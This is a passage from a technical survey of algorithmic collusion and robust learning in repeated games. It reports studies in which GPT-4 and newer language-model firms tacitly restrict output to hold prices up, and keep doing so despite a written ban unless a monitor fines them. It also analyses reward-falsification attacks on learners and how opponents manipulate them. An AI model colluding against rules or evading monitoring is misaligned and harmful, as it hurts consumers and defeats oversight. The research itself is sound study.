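Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models were colluding rather than failing to optimise. GPT-4 found the Nash strategy against both simpler opponents, and it invested close to the optimal amount even when it produced too little. They calculated that both firms would have reached the equilibrium in about three steps if they had switched to best replies at any point.

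The last two points are weak. Full investment pays whenever a firm makes more than 60 units, so a model can choose it without predicting its rival's behavior. And the best-reply firms are given the profit formula, which GPT-4 had to infer. The first point also needs a caveat, because each model was told in its prompt that it had made 150 units last time, which is the Nash quantity. A model could therefore end up there by experimenting and then returning to its starting point. Still, all nine pairs of GPT-4 firms also started at the equilibrium, and they all moved to higher prices.

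Forcing one firm to deviate would have been more informative. If both firms make 75 units, each earns 97.5. A firm that expands to its best reply of 137 units earns about 110 in the first period, but its later profit depends on how its rival responds. Deshpande and Jacobson didn't run this test on a pair of GPT-4 firms, and they leave open whether threats or "implicit trust" kept output low.

### Forcing the largest firms to play best replies

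An intervention was tested in a market with five unequal firms, whose Nash market shares were 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In three runs where GPT-4 controlled all five firms, average prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash price. The four largest firms held back output. The smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and earned over twice its Nash profit, because the others kept the price up.

Deshpande and Jacobson then required the largest firm to play best replies, and the price moved closer to the Nash level. When the two largest firms had to do so, the price was almost equal to it. In a six-firm market, average prices were up to 15% above the Nash level with no regulated firm, within 5% of it with one, and about equal to it with two. Each case had only two or three runs.

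This disturbance changes some firms' learning rules but no payoffs, so the Nash equilibrium of a single round stays the same. The new rules also change the consequences of the other firms' choices, because an unregulated firm that cuts its output can no longer expect the big firms to limit theirs too.

The rule can also give the unregulated firms the advantage of moving first. If firm 1 in the linear duopoly must play best replies, a far-sighted firm 2 does best by making 45 units, the same output as the firm whose user understated its cost, and the price falls below the Nash level. In Deshpande and Jacobson's two-firm market, moving first gains nothing because the best-reply curve is flat at the equilibrium, so a small change in one firm's output barely changes the other's best reply. The return to Nash prices that they observed may therefore depend partly on their demand curve.

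They also kept the rule in force for entire runs, so they did not test whether prices would stay low after a regulator lifted it, the way stag hunting can continue after a subsidy ends.

### Fines and written bans

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested outside rules on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer models but also no longer current. They used a market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms each make two goods. The price of each good is $100 - Q/2$. One firm makes the first good at a cost of 40 and the second at 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

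At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it produces more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper good, at the monopoly quantity of 60, each earns 1,800. Lin and colleagues found that firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market this way, without communicating, in all ten runs with unequal costs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a separate program checked the public market data for signs of collusion and could warn, fine and finally suspend a firm. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

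Enforcement lowered the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pairing different models doesn't reliably disrupt it either.

The ban changes only the agents' inputs, while a fine changes their rewards. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

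$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the probability that collusion triggers a sanction, $S$ is the sanction's expected cost and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. In this market the gain is about 356 per round, so if half of all cases lead to a sanction, it must cost at least 711. But the firms under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and how to avoid penalties. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the fines achieved without the notices.

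The score is also flawed because it measures how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, but not prices. Lin and colleagues' firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. With 85 units of each good on the market, the price is 57.5, below the Nash price of 63.3, and each firm earns slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium. The scoring rules would still class this as severe collusion. Enforcement clearly made the firms divide the market less, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean lower prices.

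### Changing how the firms learn

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) adds a penalty to the learning rule. In every round, the method reduces a firm's reward by $\lambda$ times the total variation distance between the firm's choice probabilities after its rival cooperated and those after its rival cheated. This distance is 0 if the firm behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if its choices never overlap.

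A firm that makes 22.5 units after cooperation and 30 after cheating has a distance of 1, so it pays the full penalty $\lambda$ even when nobody cheats, while a firm that always plays its Nash quantity pays nothing. Sivachandran and Paleja prove for two firms that, if $\lambda$ is large enough, Q-learning can't converge to an equilibrium that depends on punishment. Their threshold for $\lambda$ is at least the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a round.

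The theorem doesn't guarantee Nash play, because two firms that always produce 22.5 units also avoid the penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore also train each learner on invented rounds in which it cheats and collects the extra profit without retaliation from its rival. In their Cournot simulations, the penalty and the invented rounds together brought profits down to the Nash level at $\lambda = 0.5$, while blurring the firms' view of each other's quantities only partly reduced collusion. In a price-setting market, the penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented rounds alone had almost no effect.

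Another option is to use learners that can't collude. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study learners that almost never choose an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. They prove that in any finite game, these learners almost never use actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove.

Their main application is a price-setting duopoly, but we can apply the theorem to the linear Cournot duopoly if the firms choose from a fine grid of quantities:

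1. Making more than 45 units is always worse than making 45, so those outputs drop out.
2. Against a rival that makes at most 45, fewer than 22.5 units is always worse than 22.5.
3. Against a rival that makes at least 22.5, more than 33.75 units is always worse than 33.75.
4. Against a rival that makes at most 33.75, fewer than about 28.1 units is always worse than 28.1. This removes the collusive output of 22.5.

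Further steps converge to 30. But with three firms, the process stops after the first step. The two rivals can together produce anything from 0 to 90 units, so every output from 0 to 45 is a best reply to some total they might produce. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude the collusive outcome of 15 units each.

In the linear Cournot game with two or more firms, low regret rules out sustained collusion because it keeps total output near the Nash level in most rounds. This doesn't hold in every market, since Nisan and Zerah construct no-regret learners that sustain arbitrarily high prices in a price-setting duopoly where buyers have no alternative.

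Neither result applies to Q-learners, because they may accept a lower profit now for higher profits later, which a domination-avoiding learner can't do. Memory alone would not exempt them, because a domination-avoiding learner that keeps separate records for each past situation is still domination-avoiding.

### Are the high prices equilibria?

The best-known evidence for learned punishment comes from Calvano and colleagues (2020), who studied Q-learners that set prices. When they forced one firm to undercut for one period, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms. Prices settled on average about two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched off learning and examined the policies.

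After a forced undercut, the rival cut its price and both firms later returned to high prices. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*, when there was no undercut to punish. In 914 pairs, the firms returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after an undercut is therefore not evidence that the firms follow a rule for punishing cheating.

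Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed each firm's best long-run plan against its partner's fixed policy. This plan raised profits by 17.5% on average, and both firms were already playing best replies in only one pair. Calvano and colleagues had reported equilibrium play in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the two results are compatible because the earlier test considered a single change followed by a return to the old policy, while a better plan may involve repeated deviations.

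So almost none of these pairs was at an equilibrium by the strict definition. The size of the gain should be interpreted with some caution, because a partner that was still learning would eventually respond to being exploited. Longer training also reduced the gain, to an average of 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing.

Pairing firms from different training runs was a much larger disturbance. With learning turned off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. In Calvano and colleagues' version, the firms kept learning and partly recovered their extra profits after tens of thousands of periods. So the high prices depend on the firms having trained together, and an entrant or a new algorithm could disrupt them for a while.

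In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether firms would choose such algorithms. In their price-setting game, each owner picks a type of pretrained policy and a rule for updating it, much as users choose reports in Kolumbus and Nisan's meta-game. With equal costs, the owners' game has at least one collusive equilibrium for each kind of algorithm they tested, including language models. But they found no credible threats between the pretrained policies. With unequal costs, Q-learning firms colluded much less.

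A more basic objection is that learners may be unable to reach the benchmark. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study correlated equilibria in which no player earns more than its best fixed action would. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, and a computer that knows the payoffs can find one of these correlated equilibria quickly. But they prove that many standard learners can't reach any of them in some games.

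Their proof starts with a learner that faces one situation for the first half of $T$ rounds and another for the second half.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1/2 | −1 |
| **Action 2** | −1 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 0 in total. The learner in the proof has no swap regret, meaning it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. It must play action 1 throughout the first half and action 2 in at least $T/4$ rounds of the second half, so it earns at least $T/4$. It beats every fixed action because its choices follow its opponent's behaviour. Hartline and colleagues then build games in which an ordinary, gradually adjusting opponent creates the same pattern, so average play stays away from every Nash equilibrium.

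They conclude that banning all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also ban sensible learning, and they question using Nash play as the standard for competitive behaviour. They acknowledge that their games are worst cases and that learners do reach Nash equilibria in some other families of games. The linear Cournot game is one of these easier cases, because firms can learn its equilibrium from their own profits alone. If two firms in that game settle at a price of 85, the general difficulty of learning Nash equilibria doesn't explain it.

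## Learning rules that withstand disturbance, and what they cost

Designers of learning rules can rarely prevent outside interference, but they can choose how the learners respond to what they observe. Calling a rule "robust" may mean that the learners still reach the original equilibrium, that their regret grows only slowly with the size of the disturbance, or that an opponent who knows the rule can't gain by manipulating it. A rule can have one of these properties without the others.

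### Reaching the original equilibrium

Yao and colleagues show that learners can withstand falsified rewards in strongly monotone games if they accept slower convergence. Suppose the attacker's total falsification after $t$ rounds is at most of order $t^\rho$. The learners use the method of Ba and colleagues with a learning rate proportional to $t^{-\phi}$, where the usual choice is $\phi = 1/2$. Their expected squared distance from the original equilibrium after $T$ rounds is then at most of order

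$$\max\{T^{\phi-1},\; T^{-\phi},\; T^{\rho-(1+\phi)/2}\}.$$

The learning rate matters here mainly because it sets the size of the learners' trial moves. When the learning rate decays faster, the trial moves shrink more slowly, and larger trial moves make false rewards less harmful. Suppose an attacker adds 3 to firm 1's profit in the duopoly whenever the firm tries a higher output and subtracts 3 whenever it tries a lower one. The firm estimates the slope of its profit by dividing the profit by the size of its trial move. With trial moves of 1 unit, the estimate is too high by 3, and the firm makes 2 units too many. With trial moves of 0.1, the estimate is too high by 30, and the firm makes 20 units too many.

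Let $r$ be the size of the trial moves at the end of the run, which is of order $T^{-(1-\phi)/2}$. The three terms in the bound then have simple meanings:

- The trial moves themselves keep the learners about $r$ away from where they want to be, which contributes $r^2$.
- The slope estimates have random errors of order $1/r$. The learners average them over $T$ rounds, which leaves $1/(r^2T)$.
- If the average falsification per round is $c$, it can distort the average slope estimate by $c/r$.

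With a million rounds, $\rho = 0.75$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, the attacker can falsify payoffs by about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants. The usual learning rate also makes $r$ about 0.03, so the slope error is of order 1 and the guarantee is useless. The best choice in the theorem, $\phi = 5/6$, gives $r \approx 0.32$ and a squared error of order 0.1. Without an attack, the usual learning rate achieves a squared error of 0.001.

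This protection slows learning even if nobody attacks the learners. With $\phi = 5/6$, getting the squared error down to 0.001 would take $10^{18}$ rounds.

The figure of 0.1 may be too high. In the proof, a slope error of size $s$ can cause a squared distance of order $s$. But in a strongly monotone game, a constant slope error of that size moves the equilibrium by at most $s/\beta$, so the squared distance is only of order $s^2$. If the same scaling holds here, smaller trial moves would be enough, and the squared error would be about 0.03.

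In general, the best learning rate in the theorem is $\phi = \tfrac23(\rho + \tfrac12)$, for which Yao and colleagues state a squared error of order $T^{2(\rho-1)/3}$. This can't be right for $\rho$ below 1/4, because the error would shrink faster than is possible even without an attack. For budgets this small, the usual learning rate already achieves the fastest convergence possible without an attack.

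The designer has to estimate the attacker's budget in advance, and all the learners have to use the slower rule. The limit on falsification must also hold throughout the run, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who uses most of a large budget at the start. The published simulations don't test this defence, because they let the attacker falsify as much as it needs to.

### Faster learners are easier to mislead

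The same calculation shows how much falsification the learners can withstand at a given speed. Learners tuned to converge at rate $\alpha$ without an attack make trial moves that shrink like $t^{-\alpha}$. Yao and colleagues prove that these learners still reach the original equilibrium if the attacker's budget exponent is below $1-\alpha$, and that their own attack succeeds against any learners with rate $\alpha$ if the exponent is $1 - 2\alpha/3$.

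Over a million rounds with $\alpha = 1/4$, the two budgets are about 32,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants. With $\alpha = 0.05$, they are about 500,000 and 630,000. Yao and colleagues leave three questions about the gap open: which attack needs the smallest budget, which learning rule is the most robust, and whether an attacker gains by seeing the rule before designing the attack.

The shorter calculation given earlier shows that their attack needs a budget of order $T^{1-\alpha}$. The tuned learners can withstand budgets with exponents up to almost $1-\alpha$, so there is almost no gap between what they withstand and what the attack needs.

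This conclusion, which Yao and colleagues don't draw, answers all three questions for the exponent but not for the constants. No attack can succeed with a lower exponent against every rule of a given speed, no rule of that speed can withstand a higher one, and letting the attacker see the rule first doesn't lower it. The argument requires the choices to lie inside their permitted ranges, as does the attack.

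The duopoly shows why the exponents agree. To hold the firms at (24, 33), the attacker must hide the results of firm 1's trial moves, which takes a falsification of $9r$ per round if the moves have size $r$. Larger trial moves therefore require more falsification. They don't help against a rival that matches them, because the rival's moves grow in proportion.

Slow convergence alone doesn't make learners robust. The method of Bravo and colleagues converges at a rate of 1/6 at its fastest setting, and Yao and colleagues can guarantee only that it withstands disturbance budgets below order $T^{2/3}$. The method of Ba and colleagues, slowed to the same rate, withstands any budget below $T^{5/6}$.

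The bounds are further apart for an attacker who only wants to delay the learners. At $\alpha = 1/4$, Yao and colleagues can guarantee full-speed convergence only if the attacker's budget is at most of order $T^{1/4}$, or about 32 over a million rounds. They show that a budget just above $T^{5/12}$, about 320, is enough to cause a delay. The shorter calculation lowers this to $T^{3/8}$, about 180, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

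### Regret that grows slowly with the disturbance

Tsuchiya and colleagues make regret the measure of damage. They use two measures of corruption. For player $i$, $\hat C_i$ is its total deviation from its algorithm, as before, while $\tilde C_i$ adds up the largest error in each round in the payoff it observed for any of its actions:

$$\hat C_i = \sum_{t=1}^T \lVert x_i^{(t)} - \hat x_i^{(t)} \rVert_1, \qquad \tilde C_i = \sum_{t=1}^T \lVert u_i^{(t)} - \tilde u_i^{(t)} \rVert_\infty.$$

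In a two-player zero-sum game with $m$ actions each and accurate payoffs, the row player's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(\log m + \hat C_x + \hat C_y)\log m} + \hat C_x.$$

The opponent's deviation $\hat C_y$ appears only under the square root because the learners are optimistic, meaning that each acts as if the next round's payoffs will match this round's. Such a learner's regret depends on the square root of the sum of squared changes in its payoffs. If the opponent plays arbitrarily for one round and then returns to its rule, the learner's payoffs jump twice. A hundred such rounds therefore add at most a few hundred to the sum and about ten to twenty to the regret, ignoring logarithms. The square root does not reduce the effect of the player's own deviations, because each can increase its regret by the full payoff difference between a good action and a bad one.

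The proof must also show that the two learners don't keep each other moving. Each learner's regret bound subtracts a term that grows with that learner's own movement. In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two regrets can't be negative, so the total movement can't be much larger than $\log m$ plus the total corruption.

The newer method doesn't require an estimate of the corruption in advance. An older method switches to a defensive algorithm when the opponent deviates, but its upper bound on regret then rises to about $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, with a total deviation of 100, the bound would be about 1,000 for the older method and about 10 for the newer one.

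Tsuchiya and colleagues say that their bounds give players an incentive to follow the rule, since a player's own deviations count in full in its regret bound. That is plausible in zero-sum games, where a player can gain little against an opponent with low regret. But bounding regret doesn't bound profit, and in other games a player can sometimes profit by abandoning its rule.

False payoffs are harder to withstand. They enter the regret bound through a square root if we compute regret from the observed payoffs, but in full if we use the true ones. The measure $\tilde C_i$ also counts errors in the payoffs of actions that the player didn't take. At (24, 33), the attacker of firm 1 changes nothing that the firm sees, but it would subtract 40.5 if the firm made 28.5 units. If firm 1 saw the payoff of every output, the attacker would have to show that false figure in every round. An attack with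 a sublinear budget by Yao and colleagues' measure would then have a linear one by $\tilde C_i$. A linear budget makes sense here because firm 1 loses 20.25 in every round compared with its true best reply.

In games with more players, Tsuchiya and colleagues bound swap regret instead, which is a stricter measure. The other players' deviations again enter the bound only through a square root, so average play approaches a correlated equilibrium if each player's total deviation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

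These methods assume that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars, without adjusting the learning rate, would change how the learners behave. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this assumption. In zero-sum games, its learners' regret is of order $\log m$ times the gap between the highest and lowest payoff, and they keep the square-root protection. Nobody needs to know this gap in advance. In the main version, each player's learning rate depends partly on how much its opponent's payoffs have changed, so the players have to share this information. An appendix gives a version that doesn't require sharing. With many players, the method loses the square-root protection, and its regret bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ players.

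Regret can't be limited to the square root of the amount of disturbance in every setting. *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) studies players who share a set of radio channels. A player earns nothing in a round if another player or a jammer uses the same channel. Over $T$ rounds, $W$ of them jammed, the regret is of order $\log^{1+\delta} T + W$ for a small $\delta$. It grows linearly with $W$ because it is measured against what the players would have earned without any jamming, and no learning rule can recover the reward lost in a jammed round.

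Magesh and Veeravalli's method keeps a short attack from causing losses long after it ends. In some earlier methods, jamming about $\log T$ rounds while the players were working out who should use which channel could leave them with a bad assignment for most of the run. In the new method, the players explore in a fixed order, so they never collide and can recognise a reward of zero as an attack. They also exchange single bits in about $\log T$ rounds, and Magesh and Veeravalli assume that the jammer can't interfere with those rounds.

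### Opponents who plan against the learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can earn against an opponent it knows is a no-regret learner. They compare the player's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn per round if it announced a strategy, possibly a random one, and the opponent then gave its best reply.

If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the manipulator can always get almost this much by playing the announced strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best for the learner. In some games it can do better. In the following game, the manipulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

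| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |

The manipulator wants the learner to play right when it plays bottom, but the learner's best reply to bottom is middle. If the manipulator commits to playing bottom with probability $q$, the learner is willing to play right only if $q$ is at most 1/2, and the manipulator then earns $2q$. The Stackelberg value is therefore 1.

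Suppose the learner always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far, as multiplicative weights nearly does. The manipulator plays top for 500 rounds, after which the totals are 550 for left, 0 for middle and 500 for right. The manipulator then plays bottom for another 500 rounds. Right overtakes left after 50 of these rounds, but middle doesn't catch up with right until the end. The learner therefore plays right for about 450 rounds, and the manipulator earns 1,450 in total instead of 1,000.

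The learner has no regret. It earned 1,000, and no fixed action would have earned more. Its mistake shows up only if we look separately at the rounds in which it played right, where middle would have earned 450 more. Swap regret captures this by allowing a different replacement for each action:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_t(\pi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In a no-swap-regret learner, this quantity grows more slowly than $T$.

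Deng and colleagues prove that a manipulator can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. They group the rounds by the action the learner took. Within each group, that action must be close to a best reply to the manipulator's average play, because otherwise the learner would have high swap regret. So the manipulator earns no more in any group than it could by announcing that average play as its strategy. Ordinary low regret is enough if the learner has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

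The usual way to build a no-swap-regret learner is to run a separate learner for each action and combine their outputs. This raises the upper bound on regret by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of actions. With ten actions and a million rounds, the bounds that Tsuchiya and colleagues list for strategic opponents are about 1,500 for ordinary regret and 4,800 for swap regret, ignoring constants.

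Low swap regret limits what a manipulator can earn, but the manipulator can still earn more than its Nash payoff. In the Cournot duopoly, a firm that always makes 45 units earns the first mover's profit of 1,012.5 against any no-regret rival. If the rival also has low swap regret, the firm can't earn more than that.

### Learners with a budget to spend

A learner can no longer rely on low swap regret when it has a fixed budget for the whole run, as automated bidders in ad auctions do. Suppose an advertiser can afford 500 ads over 1,000 rounds. Each ad earns 1 in the first half, and either 3 or nothing in the second. If ads become worthless, the best fixed rule is to advertise in every round until the money runs out, which earns 500. If they become worth 3, the best fixed rule is to advertise in half of all rounds, which earns 1,000. An advertiser that buys $s$ ads in the first half earns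 $500 - s$ less than the best fixed rule in the first case and $2s - 500$ less in the second. At least one of these shortfalls is 167 or more, and it grows in proportion to the length of the run.

In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) therefore set two more modest goals. First, no manipulator should earn more than it could by announcing its strategy in advance. A manipulator with its own budget may announce a strategy with two phases, for example one of heavy spending and one of saving. Second, the learner should have low regret during any long stretch in which its opponent plays one fixed, possibly random, strategy. Their learning rule achieves both goals in every two-player game with budgets, with errors that grow like $\sqrt T$.

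The learner forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions and plays the best reply it can afford. To prevent manipulation, the forecasts must be calibrated, which means that they match what happened on average over all the rounds in which the learner gave a particular reply. A budget makes this harder because the best affordable reply is often a mixture of two actions, in proportions that can take infinitely many values. Fikioris and colleagues found a way to check calibration for all of these mixtures without rounding them.

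When the learner has a budget, this kind of calibration no longer ensures low regret. A learner might sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate an action's cost, make the same cautious choice in both cases, and never find out that the action fits its budget on average. Fikioris and colleagues therefore also track errors in forecast costs, and give them more weight when the budget is tight.

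They also show why simpler rules fail. A learner that doesn't randomise can be exploited even in matching pennies, because an opponent that simulates it wins every round instead of half of them. A learner that randomises can still be manipulated. In a game with three actions per player, a standard gradient method has low regret over every stretch of play, but a manipulator can earn 1/2 per round against it, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3. By contrast, they had found earlier that a one-line rule for adjusting bids in second-price ad auctions is safe under a mild assumption.

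The general rule can take many rounds to offer real protection. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, both players have ten actions, and the learner can spend 0.1 per round, the bound allows the manipulator an extra 0.7 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.06 per round over a million, ignoring constants.

### What each guarantee leaves uncovered

| Guarantee | What the learner must see or know | Main cost | What it doesn't cover |
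|---|---|---|---|
| Original equilibrium (Yao and colleagues) | Its own rewards, $\beta$ and a limit on total falsification | Slower convergence, even without an attack | Budgets of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ or more, and games with several equilibria |
| Slowly growing regret (Tsuchiya and colleagues) | The payoff of every action, and the payoff scale in the first version | Little if everyone follows the rule | Persistent false payoffs |
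| No gain beyond the Stackelberg value (Deng and colleagues) | Its own rewards | Larger regret bounds | False payoffs and the advantage of moving first |
| The same with budgets (Fikioris and colleagues) | The payoff and cost of every action, and its own budget | Low regret only against steady opponents | False payoffs and the advantage of moving first |

Low swap regret doesn't protect firm 1 from someone who falsifies its profit figures. At (24, 33), the false figures make firm 1's action look like its best reply, so the firm has no swap regret by its own records. A slower learning rate could protect the firm if the attacker's budget is small enough, but it wouldn't stop a rival from exploiting a first-mover advantage.

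These rules also do not stop a user from misinforming its own learner. In the duopoly, the best false report earns exactly the Stackelberg value, which a rival with low swap regret would allow. The rules do not protect agents that learn only once, from poisoned records, because those agents never see later rewards that could correct the error.
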